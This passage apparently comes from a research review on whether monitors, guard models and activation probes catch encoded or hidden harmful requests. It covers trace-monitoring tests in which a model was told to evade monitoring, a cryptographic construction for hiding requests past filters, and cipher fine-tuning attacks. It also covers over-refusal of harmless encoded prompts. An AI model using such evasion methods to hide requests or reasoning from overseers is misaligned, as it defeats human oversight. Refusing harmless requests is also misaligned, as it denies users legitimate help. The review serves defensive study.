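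Monitoring worked better on tasks that still require a trace. OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve hard maths problems, which took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, while doing ordinary programming work. Astra could solve them, but a monitor with full access always noticed. OpenAI concludes that Astra cannot hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, so the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that the model can do without a trace. By the same reasoning, difficult encodings of a request would be visible in the trace, and easy ones less so.

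Most of these tests involve a misbehaving model, often one OpenAI had instructed to evade monitoring, so they may overstate the problem for ordinary encoded requests. OpenAI says it is still investigating why Astra gained more control over its traces, and that it will not accept further losses beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show its models are aligned. *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), a critical commentary, predicts that within a year trace monitoring will very likely be unable to do the job developers now give it.

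### What developers could disclose

Outsiders can rarely check such changes, because developers usually keep raw traces private. Traces can contain dangerous information that the answer leaves out, and competitors could use them to train their own models. To make such changes easier to track, Davies and Bearman ask developers to report five things with each major model:

1. **Access:** whether qualified outside evaluators can read the raw traces and check relevant details of the model's architecture.
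2. **Naturalness:** how easily a person can follow the traces, on a scale from 0 to 4.
3. **Faithfulness:** how well the traces reflect the model's actual reasoning, according to several kinds of test.
4. **Detection:** what share of harmful behaviour gets past the monitoring system.
5. **Uplift:** how much better a monitor performs with the trace than with actions alone.

Davies and Bearman audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. No company had reported everything on the list, but each item was reported by at least one. The companies' methods differed too much for their results to be compared directly, and most figures came from private tests that outsiders could not repeat. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend another audit by people with deeper access, such as evaluators working inside the companies.

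The proposal lets developers choose the tests, so a company could report all five measures without counting how often its model writes out a request it has decoded. Such a count would fit naturally in the tests of faithfulness, because some already check whether a trace mentions information that changed the answer. An evaluator could encode that information and vary how hard it is for the model to decode.

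## Can a reader outside the model recover what the model recovers?

A monitor that reads only text has to repeat the model's decoding. This is easy for ROT13 but may be very hard for a cipher that one model has learned privately. Computer scientists have proved that for some models every fast outside reader must fail. A few experiments have compared outside readers with monitors that use the model's own activations.

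### A proof that some prompts defeat every fast filter

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some language models, no fast input filter can work. Their theorem formalizes a version of Wei and colleagues' informal argument that a filter must be about as sophisticated as the model it guards.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a set amount of computing. In a design from 1996, the puzzle's maker multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, to get n. The maker also chooses a starting number r and a number of steps t. The key to the message is:

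key = r^(2^t) mod n

Here "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. A solver who knows only n must square r, take the remainder, and repeat this t times. Each squaring needs the previous result, so adding more computers doesn't help. The maker, who knows p and q, can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

Suppose p is 7, q is 11, r is 2 and t is 10, so n is 77. The solver's ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker divides 2^10, or 1,024, by 6 × 10, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2^4, which is also 16. With numbers this small the shortcut saves little, and anyone could find the factors of 77. With primes hundreds of digits long and a large t, the maker still finishes almost immediately, while the solver has to do every squaring.

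Ball and colleagues then hide the puzzle in ordinary-looking text. If the hidden request were "What is the capital of Hawaii?", the construction would work like this:

1. The sender encrypts the question with the key and combines it with the puzzle. The result is a string of 0s and 1s that looks random to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle.
2. A small language model writes a harmless prompt. Such a model normally picks among likely words at random, but here the string makes the choices. If "sunny" and "cloudy" are equally likely, a 0 might produce "sunny" and a 1 "cloudy".
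3. The large model works backwards from the words to the string, solves the puzzle, decrypts the question and answers it. If a prompt contains no hidden question, the model responds normally.

Since the string looks random, the prompts from step 2 look just like the small model's usual ones. A filter would have to solve the puzzle to tell them apart, and it doesn't have time.

The theorem assumes that the filter is much faster than the model and lets nearly all harmless prompts through. The filter's developers can query the model while training the filter, but the filter has no access to the model's weights or activations when in use. Harmless prompts must also vary enough to carry a hidden message, and time-lock puzzles must be as slow to solve as cryptographers believe.

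The large model is the least realistic part. Ball and colleagues prove that such a model exists, but not that any deployed model behaves this way, and ordinary training doesn't reward a model for reconstructing the random choices behind a prompt. They accept that the model's behaviour may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have led to real losses before, such as the theft of over $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts in 2016. That is a good reason to take the result seriously, but the result doesn't measure any real filter. The theorem supports their claim that filtering without access to a model's internals is impossible in principle only in the sense that no method of building fast filters works for every possible model.

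The puzzle would also be hard to solve without writing out the steps. It takes a long series of dependent steps, and Korbak and colleagues argue that a transformer has to write down this kind of work. A transformer that followed this method would probably leave a very long reasoning trace. However, the model in the proof is an abstract algorithm and need not be a transformer.

Two further theorems apply even to filters with more computing power than the model. They show that if the sender and the model share a secret key, or if the model has a public key that the sender can use, no filter with a realistic amount of computing power can detect the hidden requests. Someone who teaches a model a private cipher shares a key with it in much the same way. But the theorems apply only to cryptographically strong ciphers. A simple letter substitution is not strong, because an outsider with enough text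 can break it by counting letters.

Ball and colleagues also consider filters that rewrite a prompt instead of blocking it, as *Blind, Not Weak* did by having a model restate each request. They draw on watermarking, which hides a statistical mark in a model's text, and prove that if a watermark can survive a class of edits, a hidden request can survive a filter that makes only those edits. No known watermark provably survives free rewording, so we can probably conclude little from this theorem about filters that restate a request in new words.

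### Answers whose harm nobody can compute

The paper's second main theorem is about an "output filter" that receives both the prompt and the answer. In this report's terms, that is an exchange classifier. The theorem holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model.

For any harmless model M, Ball and colleagues construct a second model, M′, whose answers no efficient filter can distinguish from those of M. They also define a measure of harm under which the answers of M′ are harmful. As before, M′ hides a message in its choice of words, locked in a time-lock puzzle, but this time solving the puzzle would take exponentially longer than running the model. The measure of harm is an "oracle", meaning it gives the right verdict without computing it. Ball and colleagues interpret it as the world revealing whether an answer causes harm.

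Ball and colleagues explain that they need this strange kind of harm because output filters would be trivial to build if harmful answers were easy to recognize. They have in mind cases like a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients, where the damage might become clear only after someone carries out the plan.

The theorem therefore has little to do with most encoded requests. A person who sends an encoded request for instructions has to be able to use the answer. If the answer is in plain English, an exchange classifier can read it too. If the answer is in a code that the person can undo, the classifier may lack the key. The theorem covers a different problem, in which even the recipient couldn't find the hidden message. It applies more naturally to a misbehaving model whose advice has effects that no reviewer can foresee.

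None of the theorems shows that a monitor inside the model would succeed. Ball and colleagues conclude that a system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment, but they show only that outside filters can fail. In the first construction, the decrypted question exists as an intermediate result before the model answers it, so a monitor that knew where to look could read the question without solving the puzzle again. But someone who could build such a model could presumably also scramble its intermediate results, and the theorems don't cover that case.

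Prompt guards have failed in practice as well as in theory. Zhang and colleagues note in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* that earlier researchers got past deployed guards with text the guards could not decode.

### Four monitors and seven ciphers

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) offers the most direct comparison of inside and outside readers. Some AI companies let customers fine-tune a private copy of a model on their own examples. A customer can misuse this service to teach the copy a cipher, then make harmful requests in that cipher. To test defences, the researchers built the Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness benchmark (CIFR). It includes copies of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned for ordinary purposes, such as answering questions about proteins, and seven copies that could each read a different cipher.

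Five of the ciphers turn a request into obvious gibberish by substituting letters or replacing them with numbers. The other two hide each word of the request at the start or end of a line of poetry, so the text looks like harmless verse.

The researchers compared four monitors. Two were outside readers: OpenAI's moderation service and a Claude Sonnet model instructed to look for harmful content. The third was the fine-tuned copy, which judged whether its own input was safe. The fourth was a linear probe that read the copy's activations at layer 32 of 80, at the last token of the input. The table shows the share of harmful ciphered requests that each monitor caught.

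| Cipher | In the probe's training data | Moderation service | Claude Sonnet | Fine-tuned copy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric character codes | Yes | 0.0% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Letter substitution, first key | Yes | 0.0% | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Letter substitution, second key | Yes | 0.0% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| First words of lines of verse | Yes | 0.0% | 45.8% | 87.4% | 100% |
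| Letter substitution, third key | No | 0.0% | 100% | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| Last words of lines of verse | No | 0.2% | 80.7% | 88.5% | 99.3% |
| Grid coordinates for letters | No | 0.0% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.5% |

The probe did best overall, but Claude Sonnet and the fine-tuned copy caught more on the third letter substitution and the grid coordinates, both of which were new to the probe. The moderation service caught almost nothing, so a text classifier with no preparation for ciphers seems to be useless against them.

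Claude Sonnet's results do not show that it decoded anything. Its instructions described encoded harmful content as unsafe, gave an example, and told it to mark anything doubtful as unsafe. It could therefore catch every request that looked like gibberish without decoding it. On the two verse ciphers, where nothing looked encoded, it caught 45.8% and 80.7% of requests.

The fine-tuned copy had similar instructions but had also learned the cipher, and it caught 87.4% and 88.5% of the requests hidden in verse. This is the benchmark's best sign that learning the cipher helps a monitor. An operator still can't rely on a copy to judge itself, because the customer who trained it could also have trained it to give false verdicts. Since the rule for the verse ciphers is simple, a newer outside model might find the hidden words more often than the one tested.

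### Every ciphered request was harmful

A more basic problem with CIFR is that every ciphered request in the test was harmful, because Youstra and colleagues deliberately left harmless use of the cipher-trained copies undefined. The harmless prompts were in ordinary text and went to other copies. A monitor that flagged all ciphered text would have scored 100% in every row of the table. Without harmless requests in the same ciphers, nobody can calculate the harm gap, which is the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for matched harmless ones.

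The probe could have learned an even easier distinction, between copies of the model trained on ciphers and other copies, whatever the request was about. Fine-tuning changes a model's activations, and the probe encountered harmful ciphered requests only in cipher-trained copies. This matters most for the verse ciphers, because their ordinary appearance seems to rule out a simple gibberish detector but not a detector of cipher-trained copies.

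Two other results in the paper are open to the same doubt. A probe trained only on plain text did poorly on unfamiliar ciphers. Adding one family of ciphers to the training data improved it sharply, and each further family improved it a little. Youstra and colleagues take this as evidence that the probe learns signs of harm that don't depend on the cipher. But all the added examples were both ciphered and harmful, so the probe could have improved just as much by learning that ciphers count as harmful.

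The researchers also looked for several independent signs of harm. They trained a probe, removed the direction it used from the activations, trained another on what was left, and repeated this 500 times. The first 100 or so directions separated the two groups almost perfectly, and some signal remained until around the 300th. The researchers conclude that harmfulness occupies many dimensions. But two groups that differ in format, subject and fine-tuning would also be separable along many directions, even if few of those directions had anything to do with harm.

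To check that the directions affect behaviour, the researchers added them to the model's activations. Strong additions made the model answer a plain request it would normally refuse. However, subtracting either of the first two directions had the same effect as adding it, which looks more like disrupting the model than turning harmfulness up or down.

An operator might reasonably decide that customers don't need private ciphers and block them all. CIFR provides good evidence that a probe can support such a rule, but much less evidence that the probe recovers what a ciphered request means.

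### The same probe before and after the model learns a cipher

In a cleaner experiment, He and colleagues took probes already trained to detect requests related to biological weapons and tested them on text in five ciphers that Llama 3.1 8B could not read. They then fine-tuned the model to read each cipher and tested the probes again without retraining them. The fine-tuning data were ordinary conversations in the cipher and examples explaining how to encode and decode it.

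The table gives the AUROC of their own probe design. On plain text, it scored 0.999.

| Cipher | Before the model learned it | After |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric character codes | 0.613 | 0.980 |
| Letters reordered within each word | 0.620 | 0.988 |
| Grid coordinates for letters | 0.615 | 0.971 |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 0.642 | 0.989 |
| Letter substitution | 0.615 | 0.987 |

Three other probe designs gave similar results, and the paper's headline figure is 0.9885. Only the model changed between the two tests, so its new ability to read the cipher almost certainly explains the improvement. This is the best evidence so far that an activation monitor can recover a meaning once the model can.

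As with CIFR, the result is easier to interpret if the harmless test texts were ciphered too. The paper's appendix describes applying each cipher to the user's turns, but does not specify whether this included the harmless conversations. The scores suggest that it did. Across four probe designs and five ciphers, all 20 AUROCs before fine-tuning fell between 0.57 and 0.67. If only the harmful texts had been ciphered, the two groups would have looked very different and the probes could easily have ranked one far above the other, so scores this close to chance would be surprising.

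The scores before fine-tuning were still slightly better than chance. Differences in length or punctuation might explain this, since most of these ciphers preserve some of both. Swapping neighbouring letters gave the highest average, perhaps because it leaves short words partly readable.

The AUROC scores after fine-tuning are high, but they can hide differences that matter to an operator. The probe ranked a harmless case above a harmful one in about 1 of every 1,000 pairs on plain text, compared with 11 to 29 on the ciphers. He and colleagues report no true positive rates for ciphered text at a strict threshold, so it is unclear how many harmful requests the probe would catch if it could refuse only one harmless conversation in a thousand.

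The near-perfect score on plain text also suggests that the test was easy. Elsewhere in the paper, the same design scored 96.0 on a test that mixed recorded attacks with ordinary chats, but only 68.3 on conversations about biology, some harmful and some not. Those figures are log-space AUROCs, a stricter measure than the AUROCs in the table. The experiment is better evidence that the design can recognise when a ciphered text is about weapons than that it can decide whether a ciphered biology question is legitimate, which is harder.

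In a related test, He and colleagues trained a probe only on English. It had an AUROC of 0.9988 on English conversations and 0.9966 on conversations in other languages, which supports the idea that probes can respond to meaning across surface forms. The model already knew those languages, so it didn't need fine-tuning.

The experiment did not include a text monitor, so it doesn't show that an outside reader would have failed. All five ciphers follow simple rules that a program with the key could reverse. A company that kept the fine-tuning data could find the rule in the teaching examples. He et al. point out that companies may not be able to keep customers' data, which would make a probe that needs no retraining especially useful.

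### Why one probe transferred and the other did not

Youstra and colleagues' plain-text probe did poorly on new ciphers, while He and colleagues' probe worked on ciphers that were not in its training data. The studies differ in at least four ways that could explain this.

The probes read different activations. Youstra et al. used one layer at the last token, which in a ciphered prompt may be a stray letter or digit. He et al. used every layer and combined scores from several passages. This choice can matter a lot. In Doda's work on jailbreaks, harmful requests that scored high at their own tokens often no longer did by the end of the prompt.

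The training data also differed. The probe from He and colleagues had not been trained on these ciphers, but calling it a plain-text probe is somewhat misleading because its training set came from earlier research at Anthropic on attacks that scatter a request or disguise the answer. It may therefore have learned to detect harm in unusual formats.

The two studies also measured success differently, which could explain part of their disagreement. Youstra and colleagues reported accuracy, which depends on a threshold, while He and colleagues reported AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank the texts. Suppose a cipher lowers every score by 0.4. Harmful texts that used to score 0.8 now score 0.4, and harmless ones that scored 0.5 now score 0.1. AUROC stays the same because the ranking does, but a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 now misses every harmful text.

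Youstra and colleagues trained their cipher copies to give harmful answers, while He and colleagues used ordinary conversations. Training a model to comply with harmful requests might change how it represents them.

Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. A useful first step would be to run an all-layer probe on CIFR, with harmless ciphered requests added.

Other research shows that a probe doesn't always stay accurate after fine-tuning. In *NEUROFILTER*, Das and Fioretto (2026) trained probes on the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B and applied them to the version trained to follow instructions. Probes at several later layers remained accurate, but those at most layers got worse. That training was probably far more extensive than brief fine-tuning on one cipher. Das and Fioretto recommend retraining the probes after any fine-tuning, which takes few resources.

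### Masked answers and divided requests

Das and Fioretto designed their probes for AI agents that handle private information. In one scenario, an agent talks to an insurance worker, who is allowed to learn about a patient's latest hospital visit but not the rest of the patient's medical history. The probe reads the agent's activations at the end of each request and predicts whether the person is asking for information they shouldn't have.

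In one test, the researchers told the agent to shift every letter of its answers by three places. An output filter would receive only gibberish unless it reversed the shift. The probes still separated improper requests from proper ones with high accuracy at all but the earliest layers, although the gap between the two groups' scores was slightly smaller.

The test shows that masking the answer does not stop a monitor that can assess the request. It does not show that the probes can decode anything, because only the answer was masked. The request stayed in plain English, and the probes classified it before the agent began writing. A good input filter would have had the same advantage.

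The accuracy figures are probably too high. The insurance test paired about 80 prompts with 200 patient profiles to make 16,000 cases, which the researchers divided into training and test sets. No pair appeared in both sets, but the same prompt could appear in both with different patients, so a probe could do well by memorizing the prompts.

The researchers also tested harmful requests that someone had divided into harmless-looking questions over several turns. An outside reader that judges each turn separately has nothing to flag. Das and Fioretto instead measure how the model's activations change as the conversation goes on. If a_t is the list of activations after turn t, the change at that turn is a_t − a_(t−1). A probe with weights w scores each change, and the monitor adds up the scores:

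drift = w · (a_1 − a_0) + w · (a_2 − a_1) + … + w · (a_t − a_(t−1)) = w · (a_t − a_0)

The middle terms cancel, so the total depends only on where the conversation started and where it is now, as the researchers acknowledge. The method works because a_t reflects the whole conversation so far. Training on individual changes may also help the probe learn a more general direction.

The probes in six models were over 80% accurate after three turns and over 90% at their best on a collection of 450 divided attacks and 450 harmless conversations. This result is more convincing than the masked-answer test because no individual turn contained the harmful meaning. But a text monitor that read the whole conversation could also have combined the questions, and the researchers did not test one on this collection.

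In these experiments, recovering a request's meaning was not enough if the probe was trained on the wrong kind of harm. A probe trained on general jailbreaks never exceeded 65% accuracy on the insurance requests. Within the same model, even the directions for two privacy scenarios, insurance and scheduling, were almost unrelated.

### What encoding costs the attacker

A disguise that defeats monitors is less useful to an attacker if it also confuses the model. In the earlier test by Cunningham and colleagues, scattering science questions and disguising the answers cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and to 49% with another.

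The loss is larger than it looks because each question has four options, so guessing alone would score 25%. If the model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, the share of questions it solves without guessing is (accuracy − 25%) / 75%. By this estimate, it solved about 66% of the questions in plain text, 10% with the first method and 32% with the second. The first method therefore removed most of the model's ability on these questions, and the second removed about half.

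Both methods disguised the output as well as the input, so the test can't separate the loss from understanding the question from the loss from writing in a disguise. Neither method used a simple word swap like the "food flavorings" code, where the prompt is needed to interpret the answer. Such a swap might reduce the model's ability much less. Based on the difference between the two methods, Cunningham and colleagues similarly warn that attackers can probably find others that preserve more of the model's ability.

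Stronger ciphers have so far been harder for models to use. Youstra and colleagues tried to include two in CIFR, a simple version of the RSA encryption system and a cipher whose key changes during the message, but dropped both because the fine-tuned model could not produce harmful answers in them. The secret-key theorem therefore describes an attack that this model could not carry out, although Youstra and colleagues expect future models to learn more sophisticated ciphers.

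The accuracy lost by working in a cipher also seems to shrink as models improve. Youstra and colleagues taught Llama models of different sizes a letter substitution and tested them on school-level science questions. The 8-billion-parameter model reasoned poorly in the cipher, but the gap between ciphered and plain accuracy was smaller in larger models. The team had not yet checked whether this holds for stronger models or harder tasks.

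## Do monitors detect harm, or only unusual text?

A monitor that flags everything encoded gets a perfect score on any test whose encoded requests are all harmful, as in CIFR. Such tests are common. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang and colleagues reviewed eleven papers on disguised requests and found only one that reported how often harmless requests in the same disguise were wrongly flagged, with a rate that reached 40%.

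### The harm gap in numbers

Suppose a tester sends two monitors the same 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, all in Base64. Monitor A flags anything in Base64. Monitor B decodes each request and judges whether it is harmful, with some mistakes.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | 100% | 90% |
| Harmless requests flagged | 100% | 5% |
| Harm gap | 0.00 | 0.85 |

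The harm gap is the first row minus the second. A tester who sent only the harmful requests would prefer Monitor A. But if an operator received 1,000 requests in Base64, 10 of them harmful, Monitor A would stop all 1,000. Monitor B would stop 9 of the harmful requests and about 50 of the harmless ones.

A monitor that flags nothing also has a gap of zero, so a tester needs to report both rates. A large gap doesn't make a monitor usable. Monitor B's 5% false positive rate is 50 times the 0.1% that Anthropic allowed for its classifiers.

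### Four models that refused most encoded requests

Zhang and colleagues measured the harm gap in the refusals of four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used 100 harmful requests from a public test set, JailbreakBench, and 100 harmless ones on matching subjects, so a model could not do well just by refusing certain subjects. Each model received every request in three forms:

- **Plain:** the request by itself.
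- **Template only:** the plain request after a sentence announcing that it is encoded.
- **Encoded:** the same sentence, then the request with look-alike letters from another alphabet.

A language model judged whether each reply was a refusal. The table compares the plain and encoded forms.

| Model | Plain: harmful refused | Plain: harmless refused | Gap | Encoded: harmful refused | Encoded: harmless refused | Gap |
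|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 0.82 | 99% | 99% | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 0.81 | 91% | 30% | 0.61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 0.79 | 93% | 48% | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 0.37 | 91% | 63% | 0.28 |

Llama had stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, although it looks like the safest of the four models on encoded harmful requests alone. Qwen refused slightly fewer of those requests but kept most of the gap between its refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests. The models' refusal rates differed by only 8 points on encoded harmful requests but by 69 points on encoded harmless ones. Mistral's loss of 0.09 is too small to distinguish from chance with 100 prompts per cell.

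Trouble reading harmless requests does not explain why the models refused them more often. In a later check, three of the four models read harmless and harmful requests about equally well, within two percentage points. Tülu read the harmless ones less well (78% compared with 88%), but that could explain only a small part of its refusals.

A separate run, which used the template without encoding the requests, shows that the announcement alone can cause much of the loss. Llama refused 83% of harmless requests when the template called them encoded, although every letter was ordinary, and its gap fell from 0.83 to 0.16. Llama might therefore treat look-alike text quite differently if the user doesn't announce it. Tülu's gap fell from 0.80 to 0.52. Qwen's barely moved, from 0.82 to 0.80, so its loss came from the letters.

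The results differed with a second encoding, the bold mathematical alphabet. Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones, a gap of 0.18 compared with zero under the first encoding. Qwen's gap was 0.77, close to its plain-text level. Mistral could not read the alphabet and refused everything, so it has no meaningful gap. Tülu's gap was 0.38, close to its 0.42 with look-alike letters in the same run, but its refusal rate fell from 93% to 44% for harmful requests and from 51% to 6% for harmless ones. Similar gaps can therefore occur in a model that refuses too many harmless requests and in one that answers too many harmful ones. Llama's total loss of the gap is a result from one model and one encoding, and may not hold for other encodings or larger models.

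Testing only harmful requests can also hide an improvement. Tülu's developers released versions of the model from successive stages of its safety training. Between the first and last stages, refusals of harmless look-alike text fell from 79% to 48%, while refusals of harmful look-alike text fell from 99% to 94%. The gap between the two rates therefore grew from 20 to 46 percentage points. A tester who sent only the harmful text would have concluded that training had made the model no safer, or slightly less safe.

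### Running the same test on monitors

These figures measure how often models refuse requests, not how often monitors flag them. To test a monitor, a tester would send it matched harmful and harmless requests in all three forms and record the flag rate for each set at the threshold the operator uses. The tester would also need the model's answers to the harmless encoded requests for an exchange classifier, the reasoning traces for a trace monitor, and the activations for a probe.

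Comparing monitors fairly also requires equal false positive rates. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) sets each monitor's threshold so that it flags as many harmless prompts as the model refuses, then compares how many harmful prompts each catches. The monitors did no better than the model's own refusals.

In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang and colleagues ran the three-form test on two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, using the same 200 JailbreakBench prompts. On plain prompts without a template, the harm gap was 0.75 for Llama Guard and 0.54 for WildGuard. WildGuard's gap was smaller because it blocked 45% of the harmless prompts, compared with 23% for Llama Guard. The table gives the gaps for the other two forms.

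| Disguise | Llama Guard 3: template only | Llama Guard 3: encoded | WildGuard: template only | WildGuard: encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Invisible characters | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Reversed word order | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Extra-wide letters | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Added accent marks | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

Most disguises made the guards worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but the guards did not flag everything unusual. With extra-wide letters, WildGuard showed no gap between harmful and harmless requests because it blocked nothing. Both guards also blocked almost nothing in genuine ciphers. Llama Guard 3 is built on Llama 3.1 8B, yet it kept a gap of 0.53 on look-alike letters, where the chat model had none. A model's refusals are therefore a poor predictor of how a monitor will behave,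 even one built from the same model.

The researchers also looked for prompts that a guard blocked even though the guard's activations showed no sign of the harmful content, which would suggest that it was reacting to the format. In the six combinations of guard and disguise they could measure reliably, they found at most 1 such prompt in 100. But they used a lenient test for signs of harmful content, and a stricter one raised the figure to between 7 and 26 in 100. Their conclusion that there is "little evidence" of a pure format detector is reasonable, though the result does not rule one out.

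Oblakov and colleagues compared 15 guards on disguised Russian requests. Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, caught 84% of the harmful requests, and Qwen3Guard, with 8 billion, caught 85%. But Llama Guard 4 also flagged 24% of the harmless requests, compared with 5% for Qwen3Guard. Their harm gaps were therefore 0.60 and 0.80, a difference that a test with only harmful requests would have missed. Few of these disguises require decoding, so the results are only weak evidence about ciphers.

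### Harmless requests that sound harmful

A monitor can also mistake alarming words for harm. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for this with 250 safe prompts, 25 in each of ten categories, and 200 unsafe ones. The safe prompts use words that often appear in dangerous requests, as in "How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?" Each unsafe prompt minimally edits a safe one, for example by asking about killing a person instead of a Python process. With its original instructions, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. The paper attributes such refusals to models being too sensitive to particular words.

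Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, used XSTest to check whether probes trained in English work in other languages. They compared two tests, each with 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. The easy one contrasted harmful requests with ordinary instructions from an unrelated collection. The hard one used XSTest, with its unsafe prompts as the harmful examples. (The study calls these 200 prompts safe at one point, but Röttger and colleagues wrote them to be unsafe.)

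For each test, Balani and Panda trained a probe on English activations at the prompt's last token. They then used a translation model to translate all the prompts into nine other languages and applied the probe without retraining it. The table gives AUROCs for two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

| Language | Qwen2.5 7B, easy | Qwen2.5 7B, XSTest | Aya Expanse 8B, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
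| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.990 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.974 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

The probe seemed to work almost perfectly in every language when the harmless examples were easy, but when they resembled harmful requests, it was little better than guessing in Amharic and much weaker in Swahili and Telugu. Part of the difference comes from shortcuts in the easy test, where prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.53 on XSTest.

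Poor translation could explain some of the drop, since a play on words such as "kill time" may be lost in translation. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals. The Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese translations scored about equally well, but the probe's performance dropped by 0.21 in Telugu, 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese, so translation quality probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The drop was also larger in languages that the model's tokenizer splits into more pieces, but Hindi was an exception, and nine languages are too few to separate these causes.

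The results for the better-supported languages may be too favourable, because the probe was tested on translations of its training prompts and may have recognised individual prompts instead of harm. Zhang's team withdrew one of its own results for this reason. Its probe had separated encoded harmful and harmless prompts almost perfectly, but the AUROC fell to between 0.62 and 0.81 on prompts that were not in the training data. The English scores above don't have this problem, because Balani and Panda held out prompts for the English test. It is also unclear how much of the Amharic the models understood. If they understood little, the probe had little meaning to detect, but the models could not have given much useful help either.

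These findings weaken the earlier evidence that probes respond to meaning across languages. He et al. got their near-perfect result on languages other than English using ordinary chats as the harmless examples, which made the test easy. Their cipher results may have the same problem.

Training on look-alike examples doesn't fully solve the problem. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes probes trained on XSTest and tested on OR-Bench, which also includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of OR-Bench's harmful prompts but also 29% to 42% of the harmless ones. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's harmful ones.

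A threshold set on ordinary traffic can fail similarly. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe on a model's middle layers was set to block about 1% of ordinary instructions but blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in a safety benchmark. A probe on earlier layers separated two sets of harmless prompts (AUROC 0.87) better than it separated harmful from harmless prompts (0.64), which suggests it mostly learned to recognise topics.

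### Keyword false alarms in scientific conversations

In chemistry and biology, legitimate experts use many of the same terms as people seeking weapons. In a study by He and colleagues, probes often flagged harmless conversations because of a few such terms, even after training on plenty of harmless scientific text. In one example, a novelist wanted names for fictional diseases and suggested "Neo-Ebola", and the earlier probe, from Cunningham and colleagues, classified the request as harmful.

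An example shows why He and colleagues blame the softmax-weighted loss for this. Take a harmful conversation with 20 windows of text, of which one contains an alarming word and scores 4, while the rest score −3. The softmax-weighted loss is only about 0.07, so the probe has little reason to learn anything beyond that word. The alternative averages the eight highest scores:

(4 − 3 × 7) / 8 = −2.1

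This gives a loss of about 2.2. To reduce it, the probe has to find evidence of harm in more of the conversation.

The table shows what this averaging and the penalty for uneven scores in harmless conversations each contributed on the biology tests, in log-space AUROC.

| Model | Earlier probe | Eight windows | Eight windows and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 78.8 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.9 | 77.7 | 80.5 |
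| Gemma 2 9B | 70.5 | 82.9 | 84.6 |

Requiring several windows produced most of the improvement, which was much larger than on the chemistry tests. But this requirement is weaker than it sounds because the windows overlap. Each window covers 16 tokens and starts one token after the previous one, so a single word falls within as many as 16 windows. The published formula allows all eight windows to cover the same phrase.

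To test for keyword errors directly, the researchers combined 64 biological terms with 12 innocent settings, such as crossword clues and typo corrections. A language model wrote a prompt for each combination, and another kept only the 448 that no reasonable person would find suspicious. Every probe did worse on these than on the main biology tests. The new probe's AUROC was higher than the earlier one's by only about 1.5 points on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen. A language model fine-tuned as a classifier also lost accuracy, so the problem isn't limited to probes.

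The chemistry results show the same weakness. On Llama, the new probe scored 87.6 when the harmless examples were chats about other subjects, but 68.0 when they were everyday chats about chemistry. It scored 99.9 with science exam questions as the harmless examples, perhaps because their format is unlike a conversation. Most of the probes, including the new one, also wrongly flagged players asking for advice on *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease. Requiring more evidence doesn't help with long expert conversations, which can look suspicious throughout.

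### The case for blocking all encoded text

An operator may not need a monitor that understands encoded requests. A bank's customer service assistant, for example, has little reason to accept questions in Base64. If the operator bans encoded text, a monitor that blocks all of it works as intended, and its harm gap of zero is not a defect. Such a monitor can also catch ciphers that nobody can decode, as long as they look unusual. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the argument that few legitimate users send look-alike text. They take no position on it, but they object to treating the resulting refusal rate as evidence that a model recognises harm.

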